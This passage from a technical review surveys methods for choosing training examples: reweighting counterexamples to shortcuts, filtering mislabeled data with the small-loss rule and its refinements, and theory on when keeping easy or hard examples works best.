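One of the test datasets was Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually appears in its own color. When 99% of the training images followed this rule, an ordinary model scored 50.3% on a test set in which color and digit were unrelated, and Learning from Failure scored 74.0% (averages of three runs). Training the selector with the ordinary loss instead removed the whole gain, giving 49.9%. On a version of CIFAR-10 where the type of image distortion predicted the class, the ordinary model scored 22.7%, Learning from Failure scored 41.4%, and the version whose selector used the ordinary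 loss scored 25.2%.

This is the most direct evidence that exaggerating the shortcut helps. But the ordinary selector failed for a somewhat different reason from the unsure selector in the MNLI experiment. The ordinary selector had trained long enough to learn part of the real task, and it classified about half of the Colored MNIST counterexamples correctly. The changed loss kept the selector from learning the digits at all.

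The method also worked on a naturally occurring shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, hair color is correlated with gender. On photographs that go against the correlation, the method raised accuracy in predicting hair color from 52.5% to 81.2%. Group DRO, a method that uses a gender label for every training image, reached 83.4%.

### Selectors that come to fit the counterexamples

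*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains the selector for a limited number of steps, with the ordinary loss instead of the special one, and doesn't use its confidence. In each epoch, the main model then trains several times on each example the selector got wrong and once on every other example. On two image and two text datasets, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, such as water birds photographed on land, rose by an average of 16.2 percentage points. This closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, while average accuracy over all examples fell by 4.2 points. But the researchers chose the number of steps and repeats using a small set of examples with group labels, so someone has to know what the shortcut is.

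Hu, Tu and Sang (2023) objected to both methods in *Echoes*. They trained one selector with the ordinary loss and another with generalized cross-entropy on 8,000 CelebA images in which gender and age both predicted whether the person was smiling. Over 30 epochs, both selectors also learned to fit the images that went against the shortcut. By the end, the selector trained with the ordinary loss had an error rate close to zero on these images, so its mistakes no longer identified them.

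*Just Train Twice* already stops training the selector early, but Hu and colleagues argued that without group labels there is no good way to choose when to stop. After one or two epochs, the selector also misclassifies some of the images that the shortcut solves, and those images far outnumber the counterexamples. Suppose that 7,200 of the 8,000 images follow the shortcuts and 800 are counterexamples, and that the selector misclassifies 10% of the former and 70% of the latter (these error rates are invented). The examples to repeat would then include 720 images that follow the shortcuts and only 560 counterexamples. Repeating them would still help, because counterexamples make up 44% of this set and 10% of the full dataset, but over half of the extra training would go to images that the shortcut already solves.

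Another option is to train the selector on less data, as Utama and colleagues did. Hu and colleagues found that selectors trained on a tenth of the images still learned the shortcuts fairly well. Accuracy on test images where the shortcuts held fell from 98.4% to 94.0% on CelebA and from 92.4% to 80.0% on UrbanCars, a set of composite car pictures. The selector can also be too simple to fit the counterexamples, however long it trains. For MNLI, *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) pairs BERT with a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and so can't distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor".

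Hu and colleagues kept all the data and changed the weights. After each epoch, their method halves the weight of the images that the selector gets wrong, except in classes that it has barely learned. An image that it gets wrong five times has a weight of 1/32 when training the selector and 32 when training the main model, before an adjustment that balances the classes. On the smiling task, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 36.0% for ordinary training, 35.5% for Learning from Failure and 38.7% for *Just Train Twice*. Average accuracy over groups fell from 76.0% to 69.5%. None of the methods could use group labels to choose when to stop training, which is a realistic test but puts *Just Train Twice* at a disadvantage.

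### Repeating difficult examples in language-model training

Gangavarapu and colleagues applied a similar idea to current language models in their mathematics experiment. A small selector sorted the problems after a third of an epoch of training, and they then repeated the hard ones in the training data of four larger models. None of these models needed a special loss or a selector running alongside it.

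Average accuracy over six mathematics tests rose for all four models, from 54.5% to 55.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, from 28.2% to 30.0% for Llama3.2-1B, from 17.3% to 20.5% for Gemma3-1B and from 56.5% to 58.0% for Phi-2. The largest gain is about 18% in relative terms but only 3.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell on some individual tests, including one where Phi-2 lost about two points.

Extra training steps don't explain the gains. When the researchers repeated the same number of randomly chosen problems, Qwen3 scored 54.2% and Llama3.2 scored 28.3%, about the same as without repetition. When they repeated easy problems instead, the scores fell to 53.0% and 26.6%, although neither model trained only on easy problems.

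Gangavarapu and colleagues explain the result by simplicity bias, meaning that training tends to learn simpler features first. They analyze a simplified transformer in which a feature's strength λ measures how much the inputs vary along that feature's direction. Early in training, the weight v for a feature grows at a rate proportional to λ²v², so when the weights start very small, a feature half as strong takes about four times as long to learn. In this analysis, a training method called sharpness-aware minimization spreads learning more evenly across features, but a version of it took over six times as long as standard training on a large model. Repeating the hard examples is meant to have a similar effect in less time.

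### Shortcut or typical example

In that analysis, a "simple" feature is just a strong one. It might be a shortcut or the main pattern the task is about. A low early loss on a mathematics problem could mean that the model has picked up on a familiar phrase, or that the problem is of a common type and the model has learned how to solve it. One of the six tests, SVAMP, varies simple word problems to expose models that rely on superficial cues. The SVAMP results don't settle which explanation is right, because repeating hard problems raised accuracy by 4.8 points for Gemma3 and 0.8 points for Phi-2, made no difference for Qwen3 and lowered it by 1.5 points for Llama3.2.

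Nam and colleagues found that a feature predicting the label did harm only when it was easier to learn than the task itself. They reversed the task in Colored MNIST, so that the model had to name the color and the digit predicted the answer in 99% of the training images. The model scored 99.97% on a test set where color and digit were unrelated, so it had hardly used the digit.

The training losses differed in the same way. When color was the shortcut, the loss on images that followed it quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on the counterexamples rose before it fell. When the digit was the potential shortcut, the two groups had almost the same loss throughout. A shortcut therefore shows up as a gap in loss between examples that follow it and otherwise similar examples that contradict it. Measuring that gap requires guessing what the shortcut is.

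For MNLI, the examples that the selector found easy seem to include both ones that a shortcut solves and ones that are merely typical. Ordinary training brought the loss below 0.1 on a quarter of the examples while most losses were still high, which Utama and colleagues took as a possible sign of shortcuts. Discounting the easy examples through confidence regularization raised accuracy on all four other sentence-pair datasets that they tried, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, whereas accuracy should have fallen if the selector had found only typical examples. The hand-built selector for word overlap helped on two of those datasets and hurt slightly on the other two, which suggests that the briefly trained selector had also found other shortcuts. But the selectors' accuracy on items that word overlap doesn't solve, and the larger drop in accuracy on ordinary MNLI items under reweighting, suggest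 that many of the discounted examples were also useful for training.

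## Wrong labels that look easy

The methods above train more on examples where the selector's prediction differs from the label, which harms the model when the label is wrong. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog" and the selector predicts "cat", repeating the photograph trains the model to make the same mistake as the label. Researchers who work with unreliable labels therefore keep only the examples whose loss is low early in training, a practice called the small-loss rule.

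Whether selecting low-loss examples excludes wrong labels depends on when the loss is measured. Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, so a mislabeled example has a high loss after a few epochs. Once the network has memorized the example, its loss is nearly zero and no longer distinguishes it from correctly labeled ones.

### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, turned the rule into a training method that later papers still use for comparison. They train two networks of the same design from different random starts, on small batches of 128 images. Each batch goes through three steps:

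1. Each network computes its loss on all 128 images.
2. Each network picks out the share R of the images on which its loss is lowest.
3. Each network updates its parameters on the images that the other one picked.

The share shrinks during the first ten epochs:

R = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

where T is the number of the epoch and τ is the share of wrong labels. If 45% of the labels are wrong, each network passes on 77.5% of the images in epoch 5 and 55%, or about 70 per batch, from epoch 10 onward. Using almost everything at the start does little harm, because the networks haven't begun to memorize individual images.

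The exchange in step 3 is meant to stop errors from building up, as they can in self-paced learning, where a model trains on its own selections. If one network selects a mislabeled image, the other trains on it but may rank it differently when it next makes its own selection.

Han and colleagues tested Co-teaching on CIFAR-10 after giving 45% of the images in each class the label of the next class, so that the correct label was only slightly more common than the wrong one. An ordinary network reached 49.5% accuracy. MentorNet, an earlier method that they ran with a single network selecting its own data, reached 58.1%, and Co-teaching reached 72.6%. Co-teaching's second network mattered much less when half the labels were wrong but the errors were random, with MentorNet scoring 71.1% and Co-teaching 74.0%.

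The method assumes that someone knows the share of wrong labels, and dropping exactly that share isn't always best. On MNIST's handwritten digits, again with 45% of labels wrong, dropping 56% of the images instead of 45% raised accuracy from 87.6% to 97.9%. Dropping 68% lowered it to 69.5%.

### When a low loss guarantees a correct label

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, worked out a condition under which the rule provably works. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Let T(cat, dog) be the share of cats that carry the label "dog". A network that minimizes the average loss over unlimited data recognizes every animal, but it also learns the annotators' habits, so it gives a picture of a cat a probability of exactly T(cat, dog) for the label "dog". The loss on any example is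 then

loss = −log T(true class, given label)

Suppose 90% of dog photos and 45% of cat photos are labeled "dog". A network that predicts these shares exactly has a loss of 0.11 on a dog photo with that label and 0.80 on a cat photo with it, so the correct label has the lower loss. In general, the rule separates right from wrong labels among the images labeled "dog" if dogs carry that label more often than any other animal does. The full condition also requires that "dog" is the most common label for dogs, which makes the network's top prediction correct. In this example, the correct label still has the lower loss if the network's probabilities are off by less than 0.225, half the difference between the two shares.

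The guarantee doesn't cover comparisons between images with different labels. Suppose annotators label only 35% of horses correctly, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine classes. A correctly labeled horse then has a loss of 1.05, while a cat labeled "dog" has a loss of 0.80. A single threshold for the whole dataset would admit the cat before the horse, so ranking images within each label is safer.

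Gui and colleagues tested ways to select correctly labeled images from CIFAR-10 when 40% of the labels were wrong in some classes, such as trucks labeled as cars, and none were wrong in others. Among the images that Co-teaching selected, 9.4% had wrong labels. Averaging each image's loss over many epochs reduced this to 8.0%, and also ranking each image only against others with the same label reduced it to 5.0%. Ranking within labels made almost no difference when errors were equally common in all classes. When half or more of a class had the same wrong label, some wrong labels had lower losses than correct ones.

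The theorem describes a network that has learned how the labels behave on average, and a real network at best passes near that point before it memorizes everything. Some networks also don't fit the correct labels first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, and made some of the answers wrong. The networks fitted the wrong answers somewhat earlier than the right ones, as did networks trained on MNIST images. Each training step in these experiments used the whole dataset instead of a small batch, and Liu and Lu suggest that a wrong label can then influence the network more than a correct one. With this kind of training, a low early loss would be a poor sign that a label is correct.

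### Mislabeled easy examples

Gui and colleagues' assumption is also unrealistic for human errors, which depend on the picture. *A Survey of Dataset Refinement for Problems in Computer Vision Datasets* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that an annotator could easily label a cat as a lion but is unlikely to label it as a table. Some cats look more like lions than others do. Researchers call such errors instance-dependent. These errors can produce wrong labels that a network learns very quickly.

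Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, tested how much harm these labels do. They artificially mislabeled 20,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with the chance of an error depending on the image. They then trained a network and recorded each image's learning time, the first epoch at which the network predicted the given label for the second time in a row. They sorted the mislabeled images by learning time into five groups of 4,000 and added each group separately to the 30,000 correctly labeled images, making five datasets that each had about 12% wrong labels.

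Networks trained from scratch on these datasets did worst when the data included the group that the first network had learned earliest. Yuan and colleagues call the images in this group mislabeled easy examples. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Even a network that had already trained on the 30,000 correct images learned the earliest group faster than the others, so these images seem to be inherently easy to learn.

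A second measurement supports the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues estimated how much each training image raised or lowered the loss on correctly labeled images that the network hadn't trained on, with a higher score meaning more harm. The average score was 4.96 for the 4,000 mislabeled images learned first and 3.01 for the 4,000 learned last. The first 4,000 correctly labeled images learned had an average score of −2.22, so on average they lowered the loss.

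To find out why some wrong labels are easy, Yuan and colleagues examined the network's internal representations of the images. For each mislabeled image, they divided its distance from the center of its labeled class by its distance from the center of its true class. In a run with 20% wrong labels, after ten epochs, the median ratio was 0.830 for mislabeled easy examples and 3.923 for the other mislabeled images. Of the easy ones, 53.8% were closer to their labeled class than to their true class, compared with 5.4% of the others.

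One of these images shows an airplane against a large expanse of sea but is labeled "ship". The photograph would be a counterexample to the shortcut that sea means ship if it were labeled correctly, but the wrong label makes it support the shortcut instead. This may be why such labels do so much damage. When nothing in the picture supports a wrong label, the network has to memorize that image separately, and what it memorizes probably affects few other images. Yuan and colleagues give a similar explanation but have no formal theory to back it.

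### Early Cutting

The small-loss rule can't catch mislabeled easy examples, because their losses are already low when researchers apply it. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Early Cutting, checks the early-learned images again with a later checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at about the time when it begins to overfit. Of the images selected for early learning, it takes the two thirds or so that the network learned first and removes those that meet all three of these conditions:

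- The later network's loss on the given label is among the highest 10%.
- Its confidence in the label it predicts is among the highest 20%.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is among the smallest 20%, which means that slight changes to the image hardly affect the loss.

Suppose the airplane over the sea is labeled "ship", and the later network gives it a probability of 0.97 for "airplane" and 0.01 for "ship". The loss on the given label is 4.6, and the network confidently predicts a different label. The gradient condition is meant to spare images that are difficult but correctly labeled, since the network's wrong predictions on those images may be less stable.

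Researchers usually trust late checkpoints less, because by then the network has started to memorize wrong labels. Here memorization mainly makes the check miss some errors, since a memorized label has a low loss. But the later network has also had time to learn features other than the background that distinguish an airplane from a ship.

The table compares three ways to choose 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images when 40% of the labels are wrong. It gives the accuracy of a network trained on each selection.

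| Type of label error | Lowest loss | Learned earliest | Learned earliest, with Early Cutting | Extra images removed (share mislabeled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random class | 83.0% | 89.4% | 89.7% | 98 (56%) |
| Similar class | 83.8% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 191 (95%) |
| One fixed class for each true class | 84.2% | 84.7% | 85.9% | 161 (46%) |
| Dependent on the image | 82.9% | 83.1% | 84.3% | 300 (91%) |

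With image-dependent errors, Early Cutting removed only 300 images, about 1% of the selection, and accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points. The share of wrong labels in the selection fell only from 12.5% to 12.1%. This supports the idea that a few wrong labels cause much of the harm. But the comparison includes no measure of spread over repeated runs, and the gains in the first two rows are so small that they could be due to chance.

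The loss condition matters most. In another test with the same 83.1% baseline, the full method reached 84.6%. Without the loss condition, accuracy fell to 82.4%, which is worse than no cutting, probably because the other two conditions also describe typical, correctly labeled images.

Yuan and colleagues' complete system reached 90.8% on image-dependent errors, compared with 82.8% for ordinary training, 81.9% for Co-teaching and 89.7% for the best competing method (averages of three runs). That system also trains two networks that learn from each other and averages their parameters over time, so the table shows more clearly how much the cutting contributes. On a version of CIFAR-10 with real human errors, the complete system scored 87.4% and ordinary training 80.0%. All these tests used images. Yuan and colleagues warn that the method could discard correctly labeled examples of rare classes.

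### Correct labels that look wrong

The small-loss rule also discards images that have correct labels but are hard to learn. Raising the loss threshold recovers more of these images but lets in more wrong labels. In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this trade-off by tracking how the network's confidence changes over time.

For each image and each class c other than the given one, they record the gap

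d_c = p(given label) − p(c)

after every epoch. They then apply the Mann–Kendall test, which checks for a trend by comparing the order of the values and ignores their size. If every gap has a statistically significant upward trend, they treat the label as correct. The reasoning is that correctly labeled images dominate the early training signal, so confidence tends to rise fastest for an image's true class, even when it rises slowly.

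In an invented example, two images are labeled "dog", and the network's confidence in "dog" rises from 0.10 to 0.30 on each. Both end with a loss of 1.20, so the small-loss rule can't separate them. The first image shows an unusual dog. Its confidence in "cat" rises only from 0.20 to 0.25, so the gap between "dog" and "cat" grows from −0.10 to 0.05. The second image shows a cat. Its confidence in "cat" rises from 0.20 to 0.50, so the gap falls from −0.10 to −0.20. If the gaps between "dog" and the remaining classes also grow, confidence tracking keeps the first image and rejects the second.

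Pan and colleagues add the images that pass this test to those that an existing method has already selected. One such method fits two bell curves to the losses to sort images into a low-loss and a high-loss group. On CIFAR-100, this method kept 69% of the correctly labeled images on its own and 82% with confidence tracking, averaged over four types of label error. When 40% of labels were wrong and the errors were between similar classes, confidence tracking raised accuracy from 65.3% to 68.8%. With two stronger selection methods, it gave almost no benefit for random errors. The network learns random errors slowly because they don't reinforce one another, so the loss alone is enough to find them. When trucks are labeled as cars, the errors do reinforce one another, and the network may learn them as fast as it learns unusual but correctly labeled images.

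Confidence tracking probably doesn't help against mislabeled easy examples. If the network's confidence in "ship" rises fastest for a mislabeled image of an airplane over the sea, the image passes both the trend test and the small-loss rule.

### Keeping examples where the label and the prediction agree

Another option is to keep every image whose given label matches the network's prediction, regardless of its loss. The cat-and-dog experiment used this filter with correct labels. Das and colleagues studied it with wrong ones because organizations sometimes change labels at random to protect people's privacy, and anyone who trains a model on that data has to deal with the wrong labels.

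The proof covers a simpler procedure, which replaces every given label with the model's prediction and then retrains. It assumes two classes separated by a straight boundary, with each label wrong with probability p. The first model averages over many examples, so most of the random errors cancel out, and its predictions can be more accurate than the labels it trained on. With n examples and d features, its error shrinks exponentially at a rate that depends on (1 − 2p)²·n/d. For the retrained model, the main term in the error bound depends on (1 − 2p)·n/d instead. At p = 0.45, (1 − 2p)² is 0.01 and 1 − 2p is 0.1, so retraining helps most when the labels are close to random.

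The proof also needs well-separated classes and a suitable amount of data. Ignoring constants and the effect of the separation, n must be at least about d/(1 − 2p)² times a logarithmic factor, and at most about d²/(1 − 2p)². In an illustration with two classes, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.7% when the classes were far apart and made no difference when they were close together. Replacing the labels with predictions didn't help in the cat-and-dog experiment either, but the given labels there were already correct, so the predictions couldn't improve on them.

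Das and colleagues give experiments but no proof for the filter based on agreement. The table shows averages of three runs. AG News is a set of news articles in four categories.

| Dataset | Given labels that are correct | First model | Retrained on all predictions | Retrained where label and prediction agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77% | 85.2% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
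| CIFAR-100 | 68% | 55.8% | 57.0% | 59.5% |
| AG News | 36% | 69.2% | 75.6% | 81.0% |

In the first row, the prediction matched the label on only about 31% of the images, but 76% of the labels on those images were correct. The filter helps less if the first model has already memorized the wrong labels, because its predictions then match them. When Das and colleagues trained a larger network on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs instead of 40 and had no clean data for deciding when to stop, the gain dropped from 6.3 to 4.4 percentage points.

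Discarding every disagreement still wastes information. Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, derived the best way to combine the two sources when the data form two overlapping clouds. In the case of equally common classes, their formula amounts to adding up evidence:

log-odds of class +1 = s + ŷ · log((1 − p)/p)

Here s is the evidence from the model's prediction, and ŷ is the given label, either +1 or −1. The new training target is 2q − 1, where q is the probability corresponding to these log-odds.

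If 40% of the labels are wrong, a label contributes only 0.41. Suppose the given label is +1. The target is 0.83 if the model's prediction strongly agrees with the label (s = 2) and 0.25 if it barely agrees (s = 0.1). If it strongly disagrees (s = −2), the target is −0.66, so the example counts toward the other class. The filter based on agreement would treat the first two cases alike and discard the third. Javanmard and colleagues report that a practical version of their formula beat earlier retraining methods when many labels were wrong.

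The formula also shows when low-confidence examples are worth keeping, as they were in the cat-and-dog experiment. The label's contribution grows without limit as p approaches 0, but when many labels are wrong, agreement at low confidence provides little evidence.

All of this assumes that the errors are random, so a network seldom agrees with a wrong label. On CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, about 40% of them wrong, Das and colleagues' filter raised accuracy by 2.2 points, from 55.5% to 57.7%. It gained 3.7 points with random errors in 32% of the labels, although the training settings also differed. Human errors may be harder to filter because the same images mislead both the annotator and the network, and the filter keeps an image whenever both make the same mistake.

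## Keeping only the easiest or only the hardest part of a dataset

The small-loss rule discards hard examples because many of them have wrong labels. But when most labels are correct, the hard examples may be more useful, since even a weak model can learn the easy ones. To test this, researchers have sorted a dataset by difficulty and trained a separate model on each part. Training on less data usually lowers accuracy, so the fairest control is a model trained on a random subset of the same size.

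### Data maps

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, sorted text datasets by two scores. Let p_e be the probability that the selector gives to the given label after epoch e, and let E be the number of epochs. The scores are the mean and the standard deviation of this probability:

confidence μ = (1/E) · Σ p_e

variability σ = √[(1/E) · Σ (p_e − μ)²]

Suppose the selector trains for five epochs. An example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 has a confidence of 0.96 and a variability of 0.03, so it counts as easy to learn. One with 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 has a confidence of 0.10 and a variability of 0.05, so it counts as hard to learn. Swayamdipta and colleagues call an example ambiguous if its probabilities vary widely, such as 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, which have a variability of 0.24.

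They trained the selector, RoBERTa-large (a successor to BERT), on the whole dataset. They then trained fresh copies of the same model on the third of the data with the highest confidence, the third with the lowest confidence, the third with the highest variability, or a random third. The table gives accuracy on each dataset's ordinary test and on a shifted test, which comes from a different source or includes items designed to mislead models. WinoGrande asks which of two nouns fits a blank in a sentence, and QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question.

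| Training data | WinoGrande: ordinary / shifted | QNLI: ordinary / shifted | MNLI: ordinary / shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% / 86.0% | 93.7% / 81.7% | 90.2% / 65.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% / 85.6% | 92.7% / 78.3% | 89.8% / 64.6% |
| Easy-to-learn third | 69.4% / 83.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% / 87.2% | 93.3% / 83.3% | 89.5% / 65.3% |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7% / 87.6% | 93.8% / 83.9% | 90.1% / 66.9% |

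Models trained on the ambiguous third scored 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points higher than models trained on the full dataset on all three shifted tests. The hard-to-learn third also did well, even though it contains many of the mislabeled examples. The easy-to-learn third did worse than the random third on both WinoGrande tests, but Swayamdipta and colleagues report results for the easy-to-learn third only on WinoGrande. WinoGrande's ordinary test leaves out items that simple classifiers can predict, which probably puts a model trained on easy examples at a particular disadvantage.

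Training on only ambiguous examples failed when there were too few of them. A model trained on the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande or less did no better than guessing, even after several restarts, while random subsets worked until they were down to 1%. When Swayamdipta and colleagues replaced a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples, the model learned. It beat a model trained on a random subset of the same size on the ordinary test, but not on the shifted test. A few easy examples seem necessary to get training started, even if they teach little that carries over to the shifted test.

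### When the selector is too weak

A data map requires a full training run of the large model before the real training begins. In *FTFT*, Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023) tried selectors that need less compute. They trained the main model, DeBERTaV3-Large (304 million parameters), on the third of MNLI that another model found most ambiguous. The shifted test was AdversarialNLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to exploit the weaknesses of models trained on MNLI. The last column of the table is the average over the three parts of AdversarialNLI.

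| Selector | Selector's own MNLI accuracy | Main model on MNLI | Main model on AdversarialNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all data) | – | 91.2% | 49.0% |
| DeBERTaV3-Large | 91.2% | 90.9% | 49.0% |
| BERT-Large | 86.3% | 89.4% | 51.8% |
| DeBERTaV3-Small | 87.8% | 90.8% | 49.3% |
| ELECTRA-Small | 82.1% | 90.8% | 42.6% |
| TinyBERT | 67.3% | 89.3% | 36.8% |

DeBERTaV3-Small has about a seventh of the main model's parameters but chose data as effectively as the main model did. The two weakest selectors, however, substantially lowered the main model's score on the shifted test, AdversarialNLI. With TinyBERT as its selector, the main model lost twelve points there but only two on MNLI. The smaller amount of data doesn't explain these losses, because DeBERTaV3-Small also chose only a third of the data.

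Du and colleagues attribute this to how a weak model's probabilities change during training. TinyBERT never learns the difficult pairs, so its confidence in their labels stays low and has low variability. It learns the easy pairs slowly, over several epochs, so their variability is high and many of the pairs it marks as ambiguous are easy ones. A stronger selector has already learned the easy pairs by the end of the first epoch, and its probabilities then change on the difficult pairs.

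The overlap between the groups supports this. If the ambiguous third and the hard-to-learn third were the same pairs, 67% of the data would fall outside both, and if they shared no pairs, 34% would. The actual share is 62% for DeBERTaV3-Small and 38% for TinyBERT, so the two groups hardly overlap for TinyBERT.

The study also trained models on a random third of the data. In the hate-speech experiments, the models trained on Reddit posts, and the shifted tests were six sets of posts, most of them written or altered to fool classifiers. The average F1 on these six sets was 66.9 with a random third, 69.4 with the examples chosen by TinyBERT, 73.8 with all the data and 74.5 with the examples chosen by DeBERTaV3-Small. Even the examples chosen by TinyBERT, the weakest selector, therefore gave somewhat better results than a random third, though well below those from the full dataset.

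With DeBERTaV3-Small as the selector and early stopping, the whole procedure used 52% as much computation as ordinary training on MNLI. The resulting model scored 49.2% on AdversarialNLI, about the same as training on the full dataset, so the procedure saved computation but did not improve robustness. Deciding when to stop required examples from the shifted data.

### Removing easy images gradually

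Kishida and Nakayama ran the corresponding experiment on images by removing part of the training set, with random removal as the control. They set each image's chance of removal according to their selectors' average loss on it early in training. On CIFAR-10, removing mostly hard images lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Removing mostly easy images did less harm at first, but accuracy dropped sharply once too many were removed.

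They attribute this to biases that the training and test images share. If most of the dogs in a dataset are white, white dogs are easy, and many of them are nearly redundant for training. But most of the dogs in the test set are white too, so a model that has seen hardly any white dogs will get many test images wrong.

The best method removed easy images a tenth of the dataset at a time and recomputed the scores after each round. Once many white dogs are gone, the remaining ones become less easy, so the method removes other images instead. On ImageNet, removing 30% of the images this way gave accuracy about 1.1 points higher than random removal, a gain Kishida and Nakayama estimate is equivalent to adding about 100,000 images. They didn't test on shifted data, so the results don't show whether the redundant images also encouraged shortcuts.

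### Why the best choice depends on the amount of data

Models trained on easy examples did worse on WinoGrande than models trained on a random sample, but a model trained without any easy examples could fail to learn at all. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) found a rule that accounts for both results, which is to keep the easy examples when data are scarce and the hard ones when data are plentiful.

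They derived it for perceptrons, which are classifiers with flat boundaries like those in Dohmatob and colleagues' analysis of the correctness filter. Each example is a list x of N random numbers with a label y of +1 or −1. The selector, trained for a few epochs, has weights J and gives each example a margin:

m = y · (J·x)

An example is easy if its margin is large, meaning it lies far from the selector's boundary on the correct side. It is hard if its margin is small or negative. Whether data are scarce depends on the ratio P/N, where P is the number of examples before selection.

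When data are scarce, the model can't determine even the rough direction of the true boundary. Each example carries a signal about that direction, equal in strength to the example's distance from the boundary, but the rest of its N numbers are noise. An example at a distance of 2 has a signal twenty times as strong as one at 0.1, with about the same amount of noise. When data are plentiful, the noise averages out and the model soon finds a boundary that is nearly right. A boundary that is off by a small angle misclassifies mostly examples close to the true boundary, so those are the examples that can correct it.

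Sorscher and colleagues found that, in the perceptron, keeping the hardest examples worked worse than keeping a random subset when the initial dataset was small, and much better when it was large. A standard image network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. They suggest that earlier studies missed it because those studies all started from large datasets.

How much data counts as plentiful seems to depend on the model's earlier training. For a network that had already trained on a much larger image collection, training on a selected tenth of CIFAR-10 worked as well as training on all of it.

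The rule for plentiful data also needs an accurate selector. If the selector's boundary is 10 degrees off, the examples closest to it may be far from the true boundary. In the theory, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset then brings no further improvement, and an error of 20 degrees raises that limit to 46%. A test on photographs of house numbers agreed with this, since a selector trained for 40 epochs made it possible to discard much more of the data than one trained for 4. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues more broadly that methods that score examples one by one are unsuitable for keeping 30% of a dataset or less.

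On ImageNet, selecting examples by most of the scores that Sorscher and colleagues tested worked better than selecting them at random, but only a few scores matched the results of training on the full dataset, and those needed about 80% of it. Selecting by any of the scores also made the classes more unequal in size, so the researchers had to keep extra examples of the classes that had lost the most.

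### A proof for the hardest examples

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, October 2026) proves which selection is best in a similar setting. The inputs are again N random numbers with a flat true boundary, and all the labels are correct. The selector chooses examples by their distance from its own boundary and ignores the labels. The student is a linear model trained to minimize the squared difference between its output and the label of +1 or −1. It is compared with a student trained on all the data, rather than on a random subset.

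The main theorem covers plentiful data and a selector that knows the true boundary. With φ = N/P, the lowest test error that any selection can reach is

error = φ/√(6π) + O(φ³)

or about 0.23 · N/P. To reach it, the selector keeps only about 2N examples, from two thin bands close to the boundary, one on each side. Training on everything gives an error of about 0.24 · √(N/P). With 40 numbers per example and 40,000 examples, that is 0.76%, while the best selection keeps about 80 examples and has an error of 0.023%.

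The squared loss explains why a thin band works so well. A linear model's output grows with the distance from the boundary, but the label is 1 or −1 at every distance, so no linear model can fit near and far examples equally well. If all the examples lie at the same distance t, the label equals the signed distance divided by t. Each example gives an exact equation for the true boundary, and N examples are enough to find it.

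In practice the band needs some width, and the more examples it has to hold, the wider it is. If the selector keeps a share p of the data, the squared error is proportional to

p² / (p − φ)

The numerator favors a narrow band, but the denominator penalizes keeping about N examples or fewer, because there are then barely enough equations, or too few, to solve for the unknowns. The minimum is at p = 2φ, which means keeping 2N examples.

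The band lies near the boundary because examples are most crowded there, so 2N of them fit into the narrowest space. But the formula in Dohmatob's proof implies that a band one standard deviation away, where the examples are of medium difficulty, would have an error of about 0.38 · N/P. That is 1.65 times the error of the band near the boundary, but both errors shrink at the same rate as the dataset grows. Keeping the hardest examples, right up to the boundary, gives 0.27 · N/P. So in this setting, choosing equally difficult examples matters more than choosing the hardest ones.

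The advantage over using all the data also depends on the squared loss. Sorscher and colleagues train their perceptron differently, and its error falls in proportion to N/P even without selection. Selection may therefore help much less with the losses commonly used to train neural networks.

### When an intermediate share of the easiest examples is best

Another theorem in the same paper covers scarce data, where N is much larger than P. In this case training does little more than add up the hints from the examples. The total hint grows with the number of examples times their average distance from the boundary, while the noise grows only with the square root of their number. The quality of the result is therefore proportional to

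√(share kept) × average distance of the kept examples

Keeping everything gives 1 × 0.80 = 0.80. Keeping only the easiest 10% gives 0.32 × 2.06 = 0.65, because there are too few examples to cancel the noise. The best choice is in between, where the threshold is half the average distance of the examples that pass it. That means a threshold of 0.61, an average distance of 1.22 and a share of about 54%, for a quality of 0.90. The test error is then

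error ≈ 1/2 − 0.286 · √(P/N)

With 100 times as many numbers per example as examples, this is 47.1%, compared with 47.5% for all the data. The same calculation gives 48.1% for a random 54% and 49.2% for the hardest 54%. Training on the easy examples is thus clearly better than training on either of those subsets, but barely better than training on all the data.

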